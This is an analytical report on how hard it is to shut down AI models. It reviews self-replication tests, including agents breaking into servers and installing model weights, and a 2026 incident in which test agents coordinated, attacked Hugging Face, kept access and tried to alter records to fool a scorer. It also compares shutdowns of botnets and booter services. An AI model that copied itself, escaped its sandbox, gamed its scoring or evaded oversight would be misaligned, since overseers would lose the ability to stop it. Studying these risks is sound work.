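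Even a complete download log would not show how often people run the file or whether they copy it, and internet scans miss computers that can't be reached from the internet. A government could learn more by seizing machines or requiring chips to report what they run, but it would first have to know whose machines to seize or which chips to cover.

Published images provide partial evidence of continued use. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which models had produced the images on the 4chan board. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for an estimated 42.4% of the fully synthetic images in early 2026, more than a year after Runway deleted version 1.5. But the family includes SDXL, a later model that its developer never withdrew, so the figure does not show how much version 1.5 contributed. The detector can also misidentify models, and the data include only images that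 people chose to post.

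## Tests and incidents in which AI agents copied themselves or left their assigned systems

When models have been withdrawn so far, people have decided whether they kept running, by downloading them, posting mirrors or switching to something else. An AI agent that could set up working copies of itself could keep running without their help, and cutting off its host might stop only one of many instances.

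An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it. The harness can run on almost any computer, often far from the chips that run the model. A copy of the harness alone still depends on the original model, so only a copy that includes the model's weights can keep working after the developer's data centre shuts down.

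### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) built agents from 32 language models and told each agent to copy itself to a second device. Each had ten attempts, with no human help after the first instruction. An attempt succeeded if a separate model and harness were running on the second device and answered messages. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded, including one whose model had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer.

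Larger models succeeded more often, from one in ten attempts with 14 billion weights to seven in ten with 123 billion. The difference is probably real, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of each rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

The second device was a virtual machine on the researchers' own server, and the agents already had access to it, so they did not have to break into anything. The experiment tested whether they could install and start a copy, which is mostly system administration.

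Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because an agent built on a closed model cannot fully copy itself. Its copy would send every request to the same developer's servers. They write that if OpenAI turned off the server behind such an agent, the agent and its copy would both stop.

They also report successes in harder scenarios. Some agents copied themselves without being explicitly told to, some coped with devices that lacked software or disk space, and some carried out an instruction to avoid a shutdown. A single success shows that a behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

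### Testing the skills separately

In RepliBench (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the individual skills an AI agent needs to copy itself. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a system, installing them on new hardware and keeping the copy running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

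That score is generous because a model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The institute later reported success rates of over 60% on component tasks, compared with under 5% two years earlier. Completing a whole sequence is harder than completing any one part. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four consecutive steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. An agent that could retry a failed step would do better, but one that set off an alarm might not get another try.

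The models in RepliBench had the most trouble with identity checks and setting up lasting copies. Both matter more after a shutdown than during a short test, because a surviving agent would have to find and keep new hardware.

### Breaking into a server and leaving a model there

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, of the Berkeley group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence. Each agent received one prompt and no further human help. It had to break into a web server that the researchers had made vulnerable and set up a working model and harness there. The table shows the results for the first target, with success rates that exclude runs in which the model refused to take part.

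| Model behind the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% |
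| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |

Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it copied Qwen, not itself. If Anthropic had switched off Opus 4.6 after a successful run, the Qwen model would have kept running. But it would have had only Qwen's abilities, so its chance of making the next copy would have been closer to 19% than to 81%.

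Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate for Qwen3.5-122B from 19% to 7%, and for GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%. Refusals are a weaker safeguard in Qwen than in GPT-5.4 because users can remove them by fine-tuning, so a derivative of Qwen might copy itself more readily than the original.

The researchers then tested whether the copies could make further copies. A working copy of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts against a second kind of target and 6% against a third. For the number of copies to grow, each copy would have to try, on average, more than about 11 servers at the 9% rate or 17 at the 6% rate before somebody removed it, and those servers would have to be equally vulnerable and have suitable chips.

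In a separate demonstration, a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a machine in Canada started a chain of copies that went on to the United States, Finland and India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the researchers then ended the experiment. They had chosen the target machines and arranged for each copy to find the next one, so the demonstration shows how fast a chain can spread when suitable machines are available, but not how long an agent would need to find them.

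### How realistic the tests were

Each of Palisade's servers had a single, fairly simple vulnerability and no other defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert who was not involved in the study, told the Guardian that the results might look much less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also quotes him saying that malware has copied itself between computers for decades. O'Reilly thought Palisade's test was probably the first time an AI model had done this with its own files.

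He also thought that sending those files, 100 gigabytes to every new machine, would make an agent very conspicuous. Sending 100 gigabytes takes at least 13 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A trillion-weight model compressed to 500 gigabytes would take more than an hour.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, was more worried. He told the Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. In his group's tests, Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. But all of those runs were against the same easy target, so they do not show how quickly agents are improving against defended ones.

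The tests also measured what agents could do when told to copy themselves, not how often they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues cite two studies of unprompted copying. In a 2025 study, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a suitable computer cluster and came under operational pressure. In a 2024 study, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after being told they would be replaced. Researchers designed both situations, so neither study shows how often models try to copy themselves in ordinary use.

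Developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. In 2026 Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter safeguard levels.

### What a copy needs to stay in operation

A copy needs suitable hardware to stay online after it answers its first message. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B needed one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Qwen3.5-122B needed two. Most web servers have no such chip. Even compressed, a copy of a trillion-weight model would need a server with eight such chips.

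An agent could try to rent the hardware. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, two chips cost $144 a day, or about $4,300 a month. The agent would need an income or stolen money, and an account that passes the cloud company's identity checks. If it used somebody else's machine without permission, it would avoid the bill but might lose the machine as soon as the owner noticed that the chips were busy.

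Both research groups counted a copy as successful once it responded, so their tests measured little of what happened afterward. A few hours of laboratory testing cannot show whether copies would multiply faster than people found and removed them.

For now, people can provide what is hardest for agents to get. Someone who wanted to keep a banned open-weight model running could rent a server in their own name and let the agent carry out the remaining steps. This would no longer be self-replication in the strict sense, but a shutdown order would not stop the copy.

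### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their assigned systems without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without unrestricted internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

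Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for information to help them fool the test's scoring system. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis and concluded that the agent was not trying to break things.

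OpenAI says in its technical report that during the attack, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

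The agents acted on machines at several companies, but the models almost certainly ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes as virtual computers that carry out a model's actions, so the sandboxes were separate from the chips that ran the models. OpenAI does not name the data centres, but on 25 July it stopped all inference related to the research model, which it could do only if it controlled that inference. Its technical report mentions stolen credentials, data and source code, but no copying of model weights.

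Hundreds of agents worked inside another company's network, but unlike Palisade's chain of copies, they all relied on inference that OpenAI could switch off.

### What stopped the agents

OpenAI had interrupted the agents once before the attack, without stopping the model. In early July, their activity crashed an internal software service they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, fixed some of its flaws and deployed a new version, erasing the messages in the process. The first agents that METR studied after the restart began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some agents were communicating through the service again.

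This resembles removing a hub from a network, except that the network grew back, and Albert and colleagues did not include regrowth in their experiments. OpenAI had trained the research model while its agents could use the earlier message board, and the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Erasing the board did not change the model's weights, so new instances probably started with the same tendency to look for a message board.

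The attack began to fade on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 UTC. They included all 11 agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but it thinks an outside process probably ended them, because none of the agents had discussed running out of their computing budgets at that time. It did not identify the process, so the stoppage cannot be counted as a successful containment measure.

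On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's virtual machine that they had been using. This ended the attack on Hugging Face, but from 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. By the next day they had blocked new runs. That was nearly 12 days after agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt service. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity as early as 27 June, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run.

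An unexplained mass stop of the agents weakened the attack, Hugging Face's defenders ended it on their own systems, and OpenAI stopped the activity inside OpenAI by ending the tests. Because the agents depended on OpenAI's inference, OpenAI could have stopped all of them at any point. It did not act sooner because it first failed to recognise what they were doing, and then did not know that Hugging Face was investigating the same agents. Hugging Face had published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible.

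### Shutting down a family of models inside one company

The research model's weights, its derivatives and related models remained in OpenAI's storage after the runs stopped. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked its weights. On 25 July, the company stopped training and inference for derivatives of the research model. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a version saved during training) that had been receiving little traffic.

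OpenAI owned the files and was willing to delete or move them, but it still took ten days after the alert to find the last known checkpoint. An outside authority would probably take longer, especially if a company had reason to hide a copy. But most of the activity stopped in the first two days, so the leftover checkpoint matters much more under the strict measure of success than under a measure of total activity.

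OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. METR could not query the research model during its investigation, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The response also affected successors, because OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs while it strengthened security.

GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to customers throughout because OpenAI could identify and stop the particular tests involved. Cutting power to the same data centres would have stopped the agents sooner if OpenAI had ordered it early enough, but it would also have interrupted other people's work.

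It might also have slowed the investigation. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and estimates that it spent about $400,000 in computing credits. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. This supports Vermeer's idea that defenders have an advantage while they control more computing power than the rogue system. However, METR's AI assistants made errors that its staff did not notice for some time.

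A more deliberate group of agents might be harder to stop. In 2026, METR also examined whether agents could sustain an unauthorised deployment while a company tried to shut it down. One of its investigators expected that within six months agents would be able to set up a covert and persistent deployment inside an AI company (Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026), which implies she thought they could not do so yet. She was writing in a personal capacity, just after the attack had surprised her.

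A deployment of this kind would use the developer's own chips, so powering off the main data centres would stop it. But the company would first have to know that the deployment existed, and by then it could no longer fully trust its own monitoring. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, though they did look for ways to alter the records of their actions to deceive the automated scorer.

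### Effects that outlast an instance

When an agent stops, the files, accounts and programs it has created remain. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and ended six processes the agents had started. The responders also had to preserve and remove files that the agents had stored with an outside company.

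On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, the model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next flagship model, but had different post-training. The earlier agents therefore helped a related model that never had a copy of their weights. Shutting down only the research model would not have prevented this, because the material was in ordinary files.

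Work also passed between instances of the same model. The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget, so it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time. Other agents left automated programs that sent information to the group after the agents' own runs ended. When such an agent stops, fewer instances are running, but its project may lose very little.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems.

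The package was an ordinary program, not a copy of Mythos 5. Turning off the model could not remove the package or undo what it had done on the 15 systems. The site that hosted the package would have to take it down, and the owners of those systems would have to check them. Cleaning up every machine would not stop the model from publishing another package if it was still running with the same access.

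These cases explain why a developer can stop a model and still leave part of the harm in place. The programs an agent leaves behind usually do less on their own than the agent did, because they follow fixed instructions and cannot make a new plan when something fails. They become more dangerous if another agent or a person finds them.

### Borrowed inference and carried weights

Some malware already depends on a commercial model. In 2025, SentinelLABS described MalTerminal, a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write malicious code as the program ran. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. Such a program needs an access key, a long password that identifies the account making the request. If the provider revokes the key, the program can stay on an infected computer but can no longer use the model.

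Revoking a key is much more precise than closing a data centre, and it works wherever the infected computers are. If ten thousand copies of the program used the same key, they would all lose access to the model at once. But the provider has to notice the misuse first, and the criminals may open another account or switch to a competitor. The program could then start working again with a new key or a different model, without anyone copying model weights. Similar displacement followed the suspension of Fable 5, but here the users are trying to avoid detection.

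Criminals can also run an open-weight model on their own server and have the malware send its requests there. The model's developer then has no API key to revoke. But the malware still depends on that server, so police could cut off every infected computer at once by seizing it. The malware avoids this dependence only when each infected computer has its own copy of the weights.

| Where the agent's model runs | If the developer cuts access | If the authorities close the main data centres | What they still have to find |
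|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's service | The agent stops | The agent stops if its requests go there | Files, accounts and programs it left behind |
| On one private server | The agent continues | The agent continues if the server is elsewhere | The server, as well as anything left behind |
| On every machine it has copied itself to | All copies continue | Copies on other machines continue | Every copy |

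Air and colleagues make the same point about the last row, writing that nobody can contain at a single place an agent that carries its own weights. But such an agent can spread to far fewer machines than a harness that uses inference run elsewhere, because each machine needs enough memory for the whole model. The harness can spread to cheap computers and even phones, but it is easy to cut off.

A compressed derivative can change this balance, because it fits on more machines and takes less time to send. A successor may also need less memory for the same ability. For example, Qwen3.6-35B produced a working copy in 13% of its runs, while the older Qwen3.5-35B, which is the same size and ran on the same kind of chip, never did.

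The most capable agents still run on closed models, and there is no public evidence that any of them has copied its own weights elsewhere. They are therefore the easiest to shut down while the weights stay with their developers. Their lead over agents that can copy their own weights may be small for some tasks. On Palisade's easy target, Qwen3.6-27B had the same 33% success rate as GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's rate comes from 12 successes in 36 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

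## What shutdowns of other distributed systems did

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

No government has yet closed the data centres that run most of an AI model's instances. The nearest precedent is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, which switched off a large part of a worldwide computing network within weeks. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer earns new bitcoins. The hash rate is the total number of guesses the machines make each second, so it measures fairly directly how much hardware is running.

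China had about half of the world's hash rate before its ban on Bitcoin mining, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China even after ban*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the world total dropped to 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June 2021, during the crackdown. It also reports that the total was back to 194, almost its level before the ban, by 21 December, about six months later, and reached a new high of 248 in February 2022.

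These figures imply a fall of about 70%, which is more than China's whole share. Comparing a low day with a high one exaggerates the fall, because daily estimates of the hash rate depend on how many puzzles miners happen to solve that day. Dividing the centre's monthly figures for the United States by the American share gives steadier world totals of about 149 exahashes in January 2021, 120 in June, 121 in August and 188 the following January.

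The ban left the machines with their owners, who began moving them abroad. American mining grew from 26 exahashes in June to 43 in August and 71 in January, although some of that growth must have come from newly bought machines. Kazakhstan had 18% of world mining by August, but power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners there to suspend work, and the country's share fell to 13%. Miners could ship the hardware quickly, but they also needed a building, cheap electricity and a tolerant government. World mining doubled about every 100 days from its lowest day to late December. The copies in the invented example of growth and removal doubled every 30 days.

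Mining also continued inside China. The reported hash rate there was zero in July and August, then 30 exahashes in September, or 22% of the world total. According to Forkast, the government extended its crackdowns into a blanket ban that same month. The Cambridge Centre doubts that anyone could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month to explain the increase. Its location data come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards, and miners can disguise where they are, for example by making a machine in Sichuan appear to be in Germany. The centre thinks many Chinese miners probably never stopped. They seem to have hidden their location during the summer and become less careful by September.

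In January 2022, China still had 21% of the world total, or about 40 exahashes. If it had half of the total a year earlier, it had about 75 exahashes then. The ban may therefore have roughly halved mining in China while the world total rose, though the 2022 figure for China would be too low if some miners were still disguising their location. The ban probably also held back mining worldwide to some extent, because mining had been growing and might otherwise have passed 194 exahashes well before December.

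### McColo and the return of spam

McColo, a web-hosting company in California, hosted the servers that controlled Srizbi, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that spanned the world. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) studied Srizbi from the receiving end of its emails. Together, the botnets controlled from McColo sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off.

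Disconnecting McColo did nothing to the bots themselves. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reported that the security company FireEye observed more than 450,000 of them still trying to reach the missing servers. When McColo regained a connection for a few hours through the carrier Telia, bots began sending spam again, according to Spamhaus, which tracks spam. The bots depended on McColo much as the agents in the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's inference, so disconnecting one company stopped machines in many countries from sending spam.

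Estimates of how much spam fell range from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam drop by about 60%. It thinks the lowest estimates came from companies that counted only the messages left after blocklists had rejected mail from known bots.

Clayton confirmed the drop in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, which examined email at a medium-sized British internet provider in October and November 2008. For some customers, the provider discarded messages sent to nonexistent addresses. This rule caught up to 900,000 messages a day before the disconnection and about 50,000 afterwards, according to a post of the same title on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2009). Mail from blocklisted senders also fell by more than spam as a whole. Filters would therefore have stopped much of the spam that disappeared, so inboxes probably improved less than the totals suggest.

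Spam started to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level, according to Google. Google's totals do not separate the new spam sent by the stranded bots from that sent by botnets with controllers elsewhere.

### Botnets after the loss of their controllers

The police action against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, went further than the disconnection of McColo because it removed the copies as well as the control system. In January 2021, police in several countries took over Emotet's servers and arrested two people. On 25 April, German police used those servers to send the infected computers a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*.

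Emotet returned in November with new control servers and a new version of the program. Its operators spread it through TrickBot, a separate botnet that Emotet had once helped to spread. TrickBot was available because it had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, as Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues note. The new Emotet was small at first and sent no spam of its own, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. The ten months from January to November are therefore only the time until the botnet reappeared, not until it regained its old size. In the terms used for AI models, the new Emotet was a derivative made by people who still had the original code.

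The attackers who controlled Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers from November 2008, eventually abandoned it, but its copies survived. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The attackers needed to register only one of these addresses, while the defenders had to block all 250. From early 2009, a group of companies and researchers blocked the full list on nearly every day. Two small errors in March let the attackers reach some of the machines and install a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly from one machine to another. Even so, the group cut the attackers off from most of the botnet before they gave it up.

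The defenders pointed the blocked addresses at their own servers, which recorded every infected machine that connected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records to follow infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Internet providers often change their customers' IP addresses, so the study counted IP addresses per hour to reduce the risk of counting one machine many times.

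Infections kept rising for almost two years after the defenders took over the addresses, and peaked around the end of 2010. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, the number of infected machines takes almost ten years to fall to 1% of its peak. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in countries with national centres to help people clean their computers. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. But they had some reason to act, since up to 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records.

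The campaign against Conficker left copies running, but it largely stopped their harmful activity, because a bot without instructions does little except try to spread.

Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, had no central servers to block. Each infected device stores the malware and passes it on to others. In late 2023, somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that removed Mozi from the devices it reached. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. The count covers devices that tried to infect the researchers' network and devices in other bots' contact lists.

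Earlier studies had found about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The methods differed, so these numbers are too imprecise to measure the update's effect, but Mozi clearly survived it. Mohammed and colleagues also found five variants of the malware in circulation. They attribute Mozi's survival to its decentralised design and to old flaws that many owners and manufacturers never fix.

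### Services with rivals

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription costs around $10 to $20, and many victims are online gamers. Police have repeatedly closed booters, and researchers have unusually good data on what happened afterward.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack records from a network of honeypots, which are computers that look as though attackers could misuse them. It also used the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. The researchers modelled the normal trend and seasonal variation in attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number.

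They found five such periods, all of them close to a police action, a court case or the closure of a marketplace:

- In October 2016, the hacking site HackForums closed its section for booters. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks.
- In December 2017, a court sentenced a man for his part in the booter vDOS. Attacks fell by 24% for three weeks.
- In April 2018, police closed Webstresser, a single large booter. Attacks fell by 21% for three weeks, starting a fortnight after the closure.
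- In October 2018, a court sentenced one of the creators of the Mirai botnet. Attacks fell by 40% for eight weeks.
- In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests. Attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks.

Because the researchers looked for dips first and matched them to events afterwards, some of the matches could be coincidences. Coincidence is less likely for Webstresser because the changes differed between countries. After police closed it, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia. They more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

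The 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters. The third took about 60% of the recovering market, and attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same seizures using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly reopen at a new address.

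Four years later, on 14 December 2022, police tried again on a larger scale, seizing 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people and British police arrested another. In May 2023, the authorities seized 13 more addresses from 11 booters, nine of which they had already closed once. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results using four sets of attack records and visits to the seized addresses, which police had redirected to a warning page hosted by the researchers.

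Of the 48 booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks) seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May came back, typically within two days. But the new addresses used after the December seizures attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

Total attacks recovered much better than the individual sites did. They fell by 20 to 40% after the December seizures and returned to their old level within about six weeks. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect. The December estimate may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

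The seizures hit half of the booters, but two large ones that reported more than half of all attacks escaped both times, so *s* in the displacement formula was less than one half. Those two did not absorb the lost business. Most of the recovery came from new, smaller services. Restored sites were like copies of the closed ones, and the new services were like successors. As with Fable 5, a product lost most of its users while the activity it had supported continued elsewhere.

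The closure of kino.to, a German-language site for pirated films, in June 2011 had a similar result. The economists Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert tracked German internet users through browsing records before and after the closure. In the four weeks after it, the site's former users cut their use of pirate film sites by about 30%, but their use of licensed services rose by only 2.5%. Other pirate sites soon took over the traffic, and the market was split among more of them than before.

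### Recovery times compared

The cases measure different things, such as guesses per second, emails and attacks, so a small difference in recovery time means little.

| Case | Initial fall | Time to recovery | What drove the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining ban, 2021 | About 70% on the lowest day | About six months | Miners moved machines abroad or mined secretly in China |
| McColo, 2008 | About 60%, with estimates from 5% to 90% | Four months | Unclear; the bots had survived |
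| Emotet, January 2021 | Botnet went dormant | Ten months until it reappeared | Its operators rebuilt it through TrickBot |
| Conficker, 2009 | Attackers lost control of most bots; infections kept rising | Attackers never regained full control | Uncleaned machines kept infecting others until late 2010 |
| kino.to, 2011 | About 30% among its users | Soon after the first four weeks | Other pirate sites |
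| Booters, December 2018 | 32% | Ten weeks | One large survivor, new services and a returning site |
| Booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About six weeks at most | New, smaller services |
| Booters, May 2023 | Not significant | None needed | All 11 sites returned |

Vu and colleagues say the 2018 recovery also took about six weeks, but the earlier study, by several of the same researchers, reported ten. How long an effect seems to last depends partly on how researchers model the trend that attacks would otherwise have followed.

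### Why some effects lasted longer

How quickly these systems returned depended largely on what their operators had to replace. A booter's operator mainly needs a new web address, and after the second round of seizures the median time from registering one to being back online was two hours. Miners needed electricity and space for heavy machines, which took months. Emotet's operators had lost their servers and their infected computers, and took most of a year to start again, even with another botnet's help.

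Shutdowns affected total activity for less time because customers of a closed booter could switch to another. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized addresses tried more than one of them, so many already knew of alternatives. This may be why closing Webstresser alone had an effect for only three weeks, while closing the marketplace where many booters advertised reduced attacks for 13 weeks.

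Payment services were harder to replace. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators.

The effect of arrests is hard to isolate because police usually made them at the same time as seizures. After December 2022, 23 of the 48 booters never returned, and one operator wrote that the income was too risky to rely on. Fear of arrest evidently persuaded some people to leave. But others had seen the same arrests and were back within a day, and the two Emotet arrests did not stop the rest of the group. Police arrested people connected with the Conficker botnet in 2011, after infections had already started to decline.

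Repeated action has a mixed record. The second round of booter seizures cut visits to the restored sites by 70%, but visits recovered after two weeks. By then, the less committed operators had left, and those who remained had learnt to restore their sites quickly. Vu and colleagues suggest that wearing them down might take more rounds.

A British advertising campaign shows more clearly what continuous pressure can do. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed soon after the adverts ended. The campaign closed no sites and cost only a few thousand pounds.

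### How far the comparison applies to AI models

The behaviour of users and owners probably carries over best to AI. People who lose a model look for a rival, as booter customers did, and the owners of idle AI chips would have a reason to move them abroad, as miners did, unless the authorities seized the chips. The hardware is less comparable, because a large model needs far more memory than a booter or a bot. Mining machines are specialised too, but each can work alone on a slow internet connection, so they are easier to scatter among small sites than the linked chips that run a large model. Large models should therefore spread more slowly than most malware, though small ones can reappear within days, as VibeVoice did. A surviving copy of a model is more useful than a Conficker bot, because its owner can give it work without a central server. Successors have the weakest parallel, because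 a developer has to train a new frontier model, while somebody can start a new booter with leaked code.

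## Whether successor models could still be trained

Training takes much more hardware than inference, so closing the main data centres should delay successors longer than it delays copies. The length of the delay depends on how much hardware is left, whether its owners can make it work together, and whether someone can produce a comparable model with less computing.

### What a small remainder could train

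If a shutdown missed 1,000 H100-class chips in one building, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run training job uses about 40% of that capacity.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, based on the scale that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives for models of that generation. The cluster would do about a sixth of that training in 100 days and would need about 19 months to do all of it.

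Newer models are far out of its reach. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 1,000 chips would need 40 years to perform that many.

| Chips left in one cluster | Operations in 100 days | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 times | 7% |
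| 200,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 35 times | 1.4 times |

The last row shows the 1% of the world's chips from the earlier example. Those chips are enough to train another Grok 4, but only if they can work as one machine.

Grok 4's training compute may also be too low a benchmark. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the largest runs of late 2026 could be several times bigger than Grok 4's. Developers often don't publish these figures, and a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest that outsiders could estimate.

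### How less frequent synchronisation saves bandwidth

When a model is trained across several sites, they usually synchronise their copies after every batch of text. This is far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need about 235,000 exchanges, each lasting eight days at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, so training would take around 5,000 years.

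A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces how often sites need to communicate. Each site trains alone for many batches, then sends only the changes to its weights. A coordinator averages these changes and uses the result to update the shared weights, and every site resumes training from the updated version. If the sites send changes once every 500 batches instead of after every batch, the 5,000 years of communication fall to ten. Storing each change in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce that to about 15 months.

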